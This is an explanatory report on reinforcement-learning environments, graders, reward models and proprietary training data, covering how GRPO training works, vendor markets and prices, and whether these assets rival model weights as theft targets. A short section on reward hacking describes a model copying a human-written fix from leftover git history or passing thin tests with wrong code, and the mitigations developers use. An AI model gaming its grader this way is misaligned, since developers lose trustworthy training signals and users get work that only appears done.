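# Reinforcement-learning environments, reward models and proprietary data as AI capability assets

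## What are training environments, graders, reward models and proprietary datasets?

AI developers use training environments, graders, reward models and proprietary datasets to improve a language model after its first, general training. An environment is a software setting in which the model works on a task. A grader scores the attempt. When no fixed test will do, the score can come from a reward model, which is a second model trained on human or machine judgements. Proprietary datasets contain worked examples and task descriptions that a developer keeps private. Developers build these materials in-house or buy them from specialist data vendors, and outsiders see little of the trade. Some people now argue that the materials are worth as much to a thief as the finished model.

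### From text to trained model

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a short word or a piece of a longer one. Its weights are the learned numbers that determine those probabilities. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model anyone may download, has about 30 billion weights. In a common format that uses two bytes per weight, they take up about 60 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

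Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps over several stages. In the first and largest stage, the developer has the model predict the next token across an enormous body of text. This produces the base model, which continues text fluently but follows instructions unreliably. All later training is called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer gives the model worked examples, such as a question with a good answer or the full record of a programming session, and adjusts the weights to make the tokens in those examples more probable. The model learns by imitation, so someone or something has to produce the examples beforehand. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses the model's own attempts at a task instead. A grader scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well.

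Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI. They trace the current wave of RL to OpenAI's o1, which was trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers have since added many other kinds of work. They also now feed successful attempts from RL back into training as examples to imitate, which blurs the line between the stages of training.

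### One bug-fixing task, step by step

Software repair suits RL well because programmers already write automatic tests for their code. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) publishes the complete record format of a bug-fixing task. The record identifies a Docker image, which is a packaged copy of an operating system with the software project and everything it depends on, and a commit, which is a saved state of the code, from just before a human developer fixed the bug. The instruction, written like a user's complaint, describes what went wrong and what should have happened without hinting at the fix. The record also includes the developer's fix, which is hidden from the model.

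The grader consists of two lists of tests. The "fail-to-pass" tests fail on the broken code and must pass once the bug is fixed. The "pass-to-pass" tests already pass and must still pass after the fix, so the model can't succeed by repairing one function and breaking another that the tests cover. A task in this collection has on average 5.7 fail-to-pass and 209 pass-to-pass tests, but the medians are only 2 and 68, so a minority of heavily tested projects raises the averages.

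When training reaches this task, the system starts the image and gives the model the complaint. The model then works much as a programmer at a terminal would. It lists files, reads some, runs a command, looks at the output, changes a few lines and eventually submits. One complete attempt is called a rollout. In the experiments in *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a rollout took four to six minutes on average, and scoring it took another ten to sixteen seconds. In the simplest scheme, the score is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

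The model draws its tokens at random according to their probabilities, so repeated rollouts on the same task come out differently. RL depends on those differences. The standard algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each rollout with others on the same task. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, put the usual group at 4 to 16 rollouts and give the core of the method as a subtraction:

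*advantage of a rollout = its score − the mean score of its group*

Suppose the model makes 8 rollouts, of which 2 pass and score 1, and 6 fail and score 0. The mean score is 2/8 = 0.25, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75 and each failing one gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The two positive advantages balance the six negative ones (2 × 0.75 = 6 × 0.25). The update then shifts the model's weights to make every token it produced in the passing rollouts more probable and every token it produced in the failing ones less probable. The size of each token's push is proportional to the size of its rollout's advantage.

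This method gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so a passing attempt earns credit for its detours as well as for the edit that solved the problem. Training separates useful habits from accidental ones only over many rollouts and tasks. Yuan and colleagues used 16 tasks with 8 rollouts each per update, which meant running 128 environments at once. Over 100 updates, they used 1,600 tasks.

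The usual form of GRPO also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages become about +1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a failure. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) expresses the advantage of a pass as the square root of the ratio of failures to passes. A lone success among eight attempts would therefore have an advantage of √7, or about 2.65, and rare successes like this move the weights a good deal, whether they came from skill or luck.

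If all 8 rollouts pass, the mean score is 1, and if all 8 fail, it is 0. In both cases every advantage is 0, so the task provides no signal for updating the weights, even though the developer ran eight attempts of several minutes each. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such tasks "zero-variance prompts". Between these extremes, the strength of the signal follows the variance of the scores, which is p(1 − p) for a pass rate p. As *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) explains, this peaks when half the rollouts succeed, though dividing by the standard deviation flattens the peak considerably. A task's usefulness therefore depends on the model. A task that teaches a mid-sized model something may be too hard for a small model and too easy for a large one, so buyers want tasks calibrated to a suitable pass rate.

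### Reward hacking

The update depends only on the score. Suppose the Docker image still contains the project's later history, and the model finds the human-written repair there and copies it. The tests pass, the rollout gets +0.75, and the model becomes more likely to search the history next time. Earning a high score without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking.

Zhao and colleagues guard against that trick with a script that runs before the model's first command and deletes the traces of later commits. A model with internet access might still look up the solution, and a model facing thin tests might pass them with code that gets everything else wrong. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said it took "many many iterations" to check for reward hacking. Much of the labour in a mature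 environment has gone into preventing such exploits, and little of it is visible in the task list.

### Office work and its rubrics

Few office tasks come with a test suite. A legal memo or a reply to an angry customer can be good in several ways, and the materials for it are spread across mailboxes and shared folders. Data vendors have responded by simulating whole companies, a practice *The Atlantic* reported on in December 2026. According to a summary by WOWO, a local American station, the vendor Turing has created a fictional pillow manufacturer named Cirrus Sleep, with financial records, performance reviews, internal emails and office gossip. Another simulation concerns a wrongful-death suit against an assisted-living facility and includes more than 100 invented documents, among them a death certificate. Former lawyers, bankers and consultants help write this material. Turing's competitors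 include a San Francisco start-up that builds simulated jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*) and micro1, which sells a mock holding company (Futurism, *Whale Fall*).

*AutoBuddy* (2026), which uses its simulated workplace for testing, shows how to generate a company like this. A language model first expands a short specification (line of business, headcount, period, software systems) into a detailed profile. The pipeline then creates positions, with dates and access rights, and a sequence of events such as transactions and experiments. Finally, it generates the mail, chat, calendar and files in which those events would have left traces. Because the events exist before the documents do, ordinary code can compute the correct answers to some questions for use in grading. In one example, a research lab finishes three training runs, and a house rule allows comparison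 only between runs that used the same data. The code applies the rule to compute the answer in advance, while the agent has to work it out from the files.

*WorkWorlds* (2026) takes the opposite approach and reconstructs a pharmaceutical company from records that a real one donated. It argues that an environment built around a single task omits important parts of real work and depends on its builder's personal experience. This is plausible, since a person who selects the relevant files has already done some of the job. It would also explain why vendors include the gossip.

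For most of these tasks the grader is a rubric, a written list of criteria that a language model applies to the finished work. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), a simulated company made for RL, has tasks such as deciding whether a customer can have a refund, given the purchase date, the return window and the condition of the product. Experts wrote the criteria, and the agent must meet all of them to pass. *OfficeTown* (2026), a test set, has 406 tasks and 4,836 criteria, about 12 per task, and the agent cannot see the criteria. In one task, the agent compares two ways of clamping a workpiece and delivers an editable workbook with calculation code. The criteria include whether the mechanics are plausible and whether the workbook agrees with the code.

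Under all-or-nothing scoring in RL, if eight attempts at a twelve-point assignment all fall short, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. Some environments therefore give partial credit. TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm that *TheMCPCompany* (2025) describes, scores tasks by checkpoints. If the assignment's score were the share of its twelve criteria met, an attempt that met 5 while the other seven met 2 each would get an advantage (its score minus the group mean) of about +0.22, and training would reinforce it. Garg and colleagues object to giving a failed attempt credit for being less bad than the others in its group. They propose subtracting either the group mean or the score of a minimally correct answer, whichever is higher. Their objection is less serious if the criteria track real progress towards a usable workbook, and more serious if they track polish,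 because the model then learns to produce neater work that still fails.

### The assets as objects

These materials differ a great deal in physical form, which bears on how one could copy them.

| Asset | What it consists of | Form | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | System image, project files, tools, simulated applications with their data | Files that have to run as a service during training | 0.27 megabytes to 2.5 gigabytes per coding task, in Yuan and colleagues' comparison |
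| Task set | Instructions and starting states, each with its grader | Files | Tens of kilobytes per coding task |
| Grader | Test scripts, or a rubric with a language model to apply it | Files; a rubric also needs a running model | Up to hundreds of tests, or about a dozen criteria, per task |
| Reward model | The weights of a scoring model | Files that have to run as a service | About 16 gigabytes for a model of 8 billion weights |
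| Curated dataset | Worked examples, selected for quality | Files | About 14 gigabytes of text for the 3.5 billion tokens of Zhao and colleagues |
| Data-generation pipeline | Code, prompts, filters, a choice of models | Files and working knowledge | Small as files |
| Recorded user activity | Requests, edits, messages, outcomes | Files and a continuing feed | Grows with the number of users |

The figures for task records, reward models and text are estimates that assume about 500 short lines per record, two bytes per weight and four bytes per token.

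Storage size is a poor measure of an environment's worth. SWE-Gym, an early coding collection, has about 2,400 tasks, each with its own image, and takes up 6 terabytes. *SWE-smith* (2025) plants many bugs in the same version of a project, so 125 images totaling about 290 gigabytes serve some 50,000 tasks. Yuan and colleagues used no images, kept only the project code and the Python packages it needs, and put the size of the same collection at 13.5 gigabytes.

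An environment's runtime requirements can be a bigger obstacle than its size. *SWE-Master* (2026) spreads about 13,000 images over machines separate from those that run the model. Environments on the public hub operated by the company Prime Intellect are at the light end of the range. Brown (2025) explains in *RL Environments at Scale* that each is a versioned software package with tools, tasks and a scoring rubric, and that a single command installs it and starts the training. Clones of commercial software fall in between. Barber and Denain give imitations of Airbnb and Excel as examples, and note that one clone may support hundreds of tasks.

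A reward model, like the model it helps to train, is a file of weights. *SWE-World* (2026) trains one to predict what the tests would report about a code repair, so that the developer does not have to run them. Garg and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights to read two candidate answers and rate each on a scale from −2 to 2. The file stores many past judgements in compressed form, along with any errors acquired in training.

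Data-generation pipelines are the hardest of these assets to define. The one that Zhao and colleagues built started from 6 million pull requests, which are changes that developers propose to a shared project. A language model discarded the trivial ones, leaving about 1 million. One agent then got the project to run, another wrote tests, and a third wrote the complaint. An automatic check kept only the tasks whose tests behaved correctly before and after the developer's fix. About 100,000 tasks remained, and when four doctoral students examined 100 of them, 94 were sound. The paper prints the prompts in full, and they fill only a few pages, but the pipeline also includes design decisions learned from experience. For example, the agent that writes the complaint sees the tests as well as the developer's notes, because complaints based on the notes alone often didn't match what the tests required.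 When people write the tasks, even less of the asset is stored in files. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the bottleneck was managing expert contractors and checking their work.

Developers can use recorded user activity to build the other assets. Futurism explains that a workplace's Slack messages are appealing because developers can use them to construct a realistic office for agents to learn in. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can turn its users' data into training tasks. Brown describes environments that take their tasks from a live stream of product requests. A thief who copied old logs would still lack the new requests, which go to whichever company has the users.

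### Three uses of one environment

Environments are used mainly for RL. An employee of one start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for RL environments outnumbered requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 or 20 to one. Testing uses the same parts, but the model's weights stay fixed and the score goes into a report. Brown's example is WikiSearch, in which a model answers questions by searching Wikipedia pages. A small model, Qwen3-4B, scored about 55% before RL and 89% after. Brown does not specify in the talk whether the scored questions were separate from the training questions. If they were not, the higher score may partly reflect memorized answers.

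An environment can also produce examples for SFT. Zhao and colleagues had an existing model, DeepSeek-V3.2, make five attempts at each of 25,000 tasks and kept the attempts that passed every test, 71,498 out of roughly 125,000. The grader acts as a filter, and the resulting dataset can be used without the environment. SFT can use a single good attempt per task, whereas RL needs several that differ in score. SFT is also easier to organise, and one founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier tend to prefer it for that reason. Vendors often cannot tell whether their customers are running RL or just collecting good attempts, and another founder, when asked, thought the question would be hard to answer.

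## Why do some people now value these assets as highly as model weights?

Environment vendors make the largest claims for these assets. Brendan Foody runs Mercor, a data vendor that hires lawyers, doctors, bankers and engineers to write tasks. In a talk published in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, he argued that data gives AI companies a moat, an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. He said an AI company depends on compute (the processing power used for training), algorithms and the researchers behind them, and datasets, and he called data "often the most differentiating factor". He argues that people must write most tasks because models are poor judges of work at the edge of their own ability. A model that writes a rubric for its own mistakes might get half the criteria wrong, which would make the rubric too noisy for training. As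 evidence, Foody cited Mercor's test of its own product. He said that Mercor had trained the open-weight model GLM-4.7 on 1,800 of its tasks, with about $500,000 of compute, and that the model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, makes a similar argument. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025) has the phrase "Data is a Moat" in its subtitle. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) contrasts RL with the first stage of training, in which every developer could train a base model on the same internet. Nobody has yet assembled a comparable stock of RL tasks, so developers have to build or buy their own, and their choices shape what their models become good at. Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers now acquire defunct start-ups just for their private code, because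 it can be turned into new coding tasks.

In *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, the newsletter ChinaTalk discusses competition between countries, particularly American vendors' sales to Chinese developers. It credits post-training with all the gains between releases that share a base model, and argues that a rival can save a good deal by using environments that a leading developer has already tried. The first version of an environment often has bugs or a rubric that rewards the wrong thing, and a developer may discover this only after paying for the rollouts. A rival with the corrected version avoids that expense. ChinaTalk considers this shortcut arguably more important than distillation.

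These arguments are about competition, but they also give a reason to compare training materials with weights as targets for theft. If training materials explain why one developer's model differs from another's, a thief who copies them could narrow the gap and use them again on the next model. A stolen model stays as good as it was when it was stolen unless the thief can improve it.

Many of the people making this case have a financial interest in it. Mercor sells environments. Sequoia has invested in Fleet, which sells copies of business software for training, and The Information reported that it planned to join a new round valuing Fleet at around $750 million. Staff at the AI developers have invested too. Shao (2026), in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*, lists researchers from Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), OpenAI and Meta among the backers of Halluminate, which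 simulates financial work. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reports that insiders at the same three companies invested in another vendor, and Stanciuc names Microsoft's head of AI as a backer of Plato. Mercor's chief executive had backed the environment maker Deeptune before Mercor bought it in July 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*. Insiders know better than most whether environments work, so their investments are some evidence that they do, but insiders also profit when others believe in the product. SemiAnalysis and ChinaTalk are publishers rather than vendors, but SemiAnalysis presents many of its figures as its own beliefs, and ChinaTalk relies partly on an anonymous source at a Chinese developer.

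### What developers pay

The buyers' behaviour is better evidence, since they are spending their own money. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had, by September 2025, discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Most of the prices below come from Barber and Denain's interviews.

| What the developer buys | Reported price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 | Barber and Denain |
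| One task from Mercor | $50 to $10,000 | Sequoia Capital |
| A simple copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| A quarter's work from one vendor | Often six or seven figures | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain |

Foody described two ways to set a price. A vendor can add a margin to its costs, such as $1,500 for ten hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour, or it can base the price on how much the improvement the customer wants is worth to that customer. Where several vendors offer similar tasks, competition should push the price towards cost, so a low price doesn't prove that the tasks do little for the model. Website copies are cheap under either method. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them.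 Three hundred at $20,000 each would cost $6 million, and OpenAI can reuse them for later models.

The premium developers pay for exclusive rights is the most direct evidence that they value secrecy. Suppose a set of tasks costs $1 million without exclusive rights and $4.5 million with them. If the files are the same, a developer that pays the higher price must think keeping them from its rivals is worth at least $3.5 million. But as ChinaTalk notes, a second sale costs a vendor almost nothing, so a vendor that could have sold the set to four or five developers will want four or five times the price to sell it only once. The multiple therefore probably reflects the number of likely customers more than the harm a leak would do. Part of the premium may also pay for custom work, since Mercor assigns separate teams to its exclusive customers.

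Developers are also moving the work in-house. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own team for human-made data, and that Elon Musk's company xAI has hired its own tutors from the start. In-house teams keep training priorities confidential, but they also let developers use their own expertise and avoid paying a vendor's margin, so the trend is only weak evidence that developers want secrecy.

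Scale AI was one of the largest data contractors, with revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024. After Meta absorbed most of the company, several other developers largely stopped ordering from it. Kourabi and Patel explain that these customers did not want Meta to see which data they requested most. This suggests that a developer's choice of tasks can be as sensitive as the tasks themselves.

Vendors' revenue grew quickly in 2026. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of the year, about 91% of it from developers of general-purpose AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), which describes a financial document at second hand. Mercor's June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026). Kourabi and Patel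 put the annual revenue of Surge, a competitor, at close to $1 billion. Fleet's annualised revenue rose from $1 million to more than $60 million in under a year, according to a person who spoke to The Information. Halluminate's chief executive told Shao that his nine-person company had annualised revenue in the "mid-eight figures", so perhaps $50 million, and that four of the top five closed-model developers in the United States were customers.

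Much of this money pays for things other than environments. Mercor also sells evaluations and its experts' time, and Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* reports that contractors receive 60 to 70% of what Mercor bills. Shao reports that nearly half of Scale's new data-training projects involve RL environments. Annualised figures also assume that a vendor's best recent month or quarter will repeat all year.

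Some of Foody's numbers are hard to reconcile. He said that some leading developers might buy 50,000 tasks a month, and he gave $2,000 as a price for legal tasks. Two developers buying at that rate and price would spend $2.4 billion a year, which is more than Mercor's annualised revenue in June. Either most of those tasks cost far less than $2,000 or very few developers buy that many.

### One model, or every later model

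*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, compares what a thief would gain by stealing model weights with what they would gain by stealing "algorithmic insights", meaning new techniques and know-how that materially improve AI systems. Stolen weights give "immediate, deployable capability". The thief can run the model, adapt it with further training and make money from it without doing any research. A stolen insight can't be run, but the thief can apply it to several generations of models and fit it to their own systems.

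Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a developer trains a reward model on people's preferences and then uses its scores for RL. Someone who had stolen the core techniques before they were published would have had no new model to run, but could have improved every language model they trained from then on. The researchers conclude that certain insights are in some respects more valuable strategically than any single model, provided the thief has enough compute, data and engineering talent to use them. A thief without those resources might still sell the insight to someone who has them.

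This argument applies less well to raw datasets, because RAND's definition of an insight covers methods of curating data but not the datasets themselves. A data-generation pipeline fits the definition well. A purchased set of 10,000 tasks is closer to data, but as with an insight, its owner can use it to train more than one model. How many models it can improve depends on how quickly they become too capable to learn from it.

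### The argument that weights remain the main prize

There are good reasons to prioritize weights, as RAND's earlier security framework did in 2024. A model's weights already contain what it learned from RL environments and from text. According to Barber and Denain, the environment vendor Mechanize estimates that a developer spends around $2,400 on compute for each task during RL. Someone who steals the finished weights needs only the hardware to run them, while someone who steals a $1,000 task still has to pay for that compute and also needs a good base model and a working RL system.

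Stolen weights also help a thief train the next model. The thief can have the stolen model write as many worked examples as they like for SFT, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can also reveal some of the innovations that went into them. Foody, who has an interest in stressing how much models depend on human experts, conceded that a weaker model can learn from tasks written by a stronger one. A developer that has fallen behind could therefore steal a leading model and have it write environments.

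This argument is weakest for a thief who wants to overtake the leader. If Foody is right about models' judgement of their own work, the stolen model can no longer reliably write and grade harder tasks once the thief's own model has caught up with it, so the thief needs new tasks from another source. Weights still look like the better thing to steal for a thief who only wants to catch up.

### The argument that skill is the scarce asset

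Jerry Wu, chief executive of Halluminate, which sells environments, told Shao that the company's intellectual property was its ability to keep producing complexity "generation after generation". He estimates that environments must become roughly twice as complex every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models. On this view, stolen environments would soon be outdated, but the company could still make new ones.

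Good environments are hard to make and hard to recognise among the many bad ones. One researcher at an AI developer complained to Barber and Denain of a "large amount of useless bad environments", most of them buggy website copies hastily generated with AI. ChinaTalk mentions reports that Chinese developers buy the same products American developers have bought, because they take the earlier purchase as a sign of quality. Exclusive rights can't fully prevent developers from benefiting from a rival's purchases, since a vendor that may not resell an environment still knows which mistakes to avoid in the next one.

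Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs* similarly attributes the lasting differences between Chinese and American AI companies to how they organise their scientists, data and computing hardware, which it describes as largely similar. This is one visitor's judgement, and similar resources need not be equally good.

Anthropic's purchasing also fits the view that the files are commodities. Kourabi and Patel believe it works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new vendor's first customer. They think it wants many suppliers so that prices fall and outside investors bear some of the cost. But Anthropic also signs exclusive contracts, so it evidently doesn't regard all environments as interchangeable. It may want suppliers to compete for its orders without selling what they build for it to anyone else.

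Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, according to 茄子's summary. This suggests that most of the price pays for experts' time. Investors who value Mercor at $20 billion are probably paying more for its network of experts and future orders than for the tasks it has already written. The valuation had doubled since October 2025 despite a security breach in March 2026. Mercor says the breach had very little effect on customers' data, so the increase doesn't show what would happen to a vendor that lost its whole catalogue.

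A finished environment also has value apart from the skill needed to build it, because anyone who copies it gets the results of that skill. For example, a rubric that has passed many rounds of checks for reward hacking is useful to someone who could never have written it. Foody said that Mercor had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in ready-made datasets that it sells to several customers. A competitor that copied them would save a lot of money, at least until the tasks became too easy.

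### How much the spending proves

Barber and Denain compare Anthropic's $1 billion for environments with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research and development compute in 2026. On those figures, environments cost about 5% as much as compute. However, the figures come from different companies, and OpenAI is the larger spender. Anthropic had also only discussed spending the $1 billion, over a twelve-month period that began in 2025.

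Anthropic's IPO filing allows a rough check within one company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026 and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and internal use. If Anthropic did spend $1 billion on environments over a year, the half-year amount would be $500 million, or at most about 8% of the research figure. The true share could be higher, because nobody has published what Anthropic spent on environments and the vendors have grown much larger since that spending was discussed in 2025.

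Environments can be indispensable even though they take up a small share of the budget. Barber and Denain point out that without varied, good tasks, a developer risks wasting much of the compute it puts into RL. But the low cost of environments limits how much a thief can save. A rival with $10 billion for compute could probably buy or commission a large collection of its own, so theft would mainly save it time and give it access to exclusive material. A rival without the compute could not make full use of a leading developer's collection.

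A company that adapts an open-weight model to one profession may spend more on tasks than on compute. If the 1,800 tasks in Mercor's demonstration had cost $2,000 each, the total would have been $3.6 million, about seven times the $500,000 of compute. At that price, stealing the tasks would save such a company most of its costs, although it would end up with a specialised model and not a general one.

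The three views therefore differ on three questions that evidence can settle. The first is whether training on the asset makes a model much better than training on ordinary materials would. The second is whether another developer would get a similar improvement from the same files with a different base model and training system. The case for environments depends on the answer to both being yes, while those who put weights first expect much of the benefit to stay in the model that the original owner trained. The third is whether the owner can keep the asset exclusive, or whether rivals will soon rebuild it, buy something similar or learn enough from the people who made it to match it.

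## How much of a model's ability comes from its data and environments?

If training materials matter as much as their sellers claim, a model trained on better materials should clearly beat an otherwise identical model. Researchers test this with ablations, experiments that change one part of training and keep the rest fixed. The best public ablations are on pretraining, the stage that produces the base model. There is less evidence on post-training, and most of it comes from developers' own reports.

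### The same compute on different text

Researchers usually express the value of a dataset as a compute multiplier. If a model needs 10 units of compute to reach a certain test score with one dataset and only 5 with another, the second dataset has a multiplier of 2 relative to the first. DataComp-LM, a large comparison from 2024, tested many web datasets this way. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025), the DataComp-LM team claimed a multiplier of 10 for the dataset they had filtered themselves, but most of the older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another.

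Forecasters long had no separate place for such gains. They split AI progress into growing compute and "algorithmic progress", and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the conventional formula:

*C = A × T*

Here C is an index of ability, T is training compute and A is the state of the algorithms. Nobody can observe A directly, so researchers infer it from the growth in ability that compute doesn't explain. If the index rises twelvefold while compute rises fourfold, A must have tripled. But better data raises A just as better model design does, so some of the gains attributed to algorithms may come from data.

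Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the progress credited to algorithms comes from better data. His main example compares two open-weight models, Llama 2 and the later Qwen3. He considers their architectures and training methods practically identical, yet Qwen3 is far better. He credits its data, which is more plentiful and includes vast amounts of machine-generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. By better data, he means data that resembles the tasks developers care about and measure. He expects that Llama 2 would still do better on a quiz about obscure forum posts from 2008. Millidge admits that he has no detailed evidence. He proposes training an old and a new model recipe on both old and new data with equal compute, and says he would bet that the data matters more.

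About a year later, Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, and his co-author Han ran a similar experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The latest, UltraFineWeb, starts from scrapes of the whole internet and keeps the pages that a trained classifier predicts will improve a model. Patel and Han then tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

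At the largest compute budget, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data had a multiplier of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe.

Multiplying the data gain of 12.0 by the recipe gain of 3.7 gives about 44, which overstates the total. When Patel and Han measured both changes together, they found a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. The two kinds of progress therefore overlap, and the credit due to each depends on which comes first. Upgrading the data first brings a factor of 12 and leaves about 1.25 for the recipe, while upgrading the recipe first brings 3.7 and leaves about 4 for the data. Data contributes more in either order, but only slightly more when the recipe comes first. Patel and Han call the gains mostly independent because adding a data effect and a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in test scores, but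 independent effects on scores don't imply that the compute savings multiply.

The result also depends on the test. The Pile, a collection of 22 sources including medical papers, legal opinions and patents, gave worse results than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han suspect that this material helps little with multiple-choice questions in everyday English. They expect coding tests to give very different numbers.

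The small scale of the experiments is a bigger worry. The largest runs used 10^19 arithmetic operations, while Gundlach and colleagues put a 2023 compute budget at 1.3 × 10^22, more than a thousand times as much. Patel and Han think large models may have enough capacity to train on mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering could even hurt a large model, because the model would have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times. Many improvements in model design also kept very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that experiments with small models don't measure.

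Most of the collections in this experiment are selections from the same public archive, Common Crawl. The experiment therefore measures how much good selection helps, not how much a model gains from the data that vendors sell, which is private records and text that experts are paid to write.

### Better data or more compute?

A well-known estimate held that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues changed the components of a small model one at a time to see which could account for this gain. Together, the improvements they tested made the modern design only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, an older kind of language model.

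However, Transformers, the design behind today's language models, pull further ahead of LSTMs as compute increases. Extrapolating to the 2023 compute budget, Gundlach and colleagues credit a factor of 352 to the switch to Transformers and 3.7 to a better balance between model size and amount of text. Including smaller improvements brings the total to about 3,360. That leaves a factor of 6.5 for everything else, and data selection is only one possible source.

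On this account, a few old inventions have kept producing gains because developers kept buying more compute. The account may be right, but it doesn't show that data matters little. Gundlach and colleagues ran no dataset experiments. They used other people's work to estimate that data contributed at most a factor of 3, and left this figure out of their main total because they considered it too uncertain. They also measured progress by how well models predict text, which is a poor way to compare datasets. A dataset full of worked mathematics could greatly improve a model's mathematics but hardly change how well it predicts ordinary web pages.

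Anson Ho, who co-wrote the 22,000 estimate, compares the two explanations in Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*. His best guess is that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 times. At tenfold a year, it would have fallen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that the modest differences between the two models' designs could explain a drop that large, and he thinks better data accounts for much of the rest. Training on another model's outputs can be especially efficient. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the compute.

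Yet some studies that try to exclude models trained this way still find very fast progress, so Ho isn't sure that data explains enough of it. He also has doubts about the other explanation, because it extrapolates from small experiments across up to five orders of magnitude and can't easily account for a recent year in which models improved while training compute hardly grew. He concludes that both effects are important but that neither fully explains the measured progress.

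This research supports, at most, the conclusion that data matters a lot in pretraining, probably more than recent changes in model design. Ho notes that developers publish too little about their compute for anyone to work out a trend for post-training materials, which are what a thief would want.

### New releases on old base models

Comparing two models that a developer built on the same base model might help show what later training adds, because the first round of pretraining can't explain the difference between them. Kourabi and Patel claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model, and that 18 months of progress therefore came only from post-training and more RL compute. ChinaTalk makes the same claim about two later pairs, Anthropic's Opus 5 and 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 5.6, but doesn't give a basis for it.

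"Alone" is too strong even by Kourabi and Patel's account. They explain that developers also do mid-training, a further round of next-token prediction on selected material, and that OpenAI's models learned about more recent events this way. They expect OpenAI to use 5 to 10 trillion tokens for it. For comparison, the Chinese company Xiaomi used 30 trillion tokens for the entire pretraining of its largest model, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). A base model trained on another 5 to 10 trillion tokens is no longer the same base model in any useful sense, so the claim holds only if mid-training counts as part of post-training.

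OpenAI may also be unusual. Kourabi and Patel say that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained much from larger pretraining runs over the same period. They believe Google used less than 5% as much compute to post-train Gemini 2.5 Pro as to pretrain it. So a developer can apparently keep up for a while by improving an old base model, though others did so by building new ones.

The base model matters even when it is shared. A model learns nothing from tasks it always fails, so Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that a model passes at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A model with a 2% pass rate has a 73% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, while a weaker model with a 0.02% pass rate has a chance of about 1% and would learn almost nothing from the same task. Millidge argues that RL began to work because base models had become good enough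 to succeed occasionally, which he attributes largely to better data.

### Scores before and after RL

According to ChinaTalk, Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, owes most of its gains to RL, while Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6 seems to have gained more from SFT. ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese developers may do more distillation, which makes SFT more productive, or that the companies' other post-training methods may differ.

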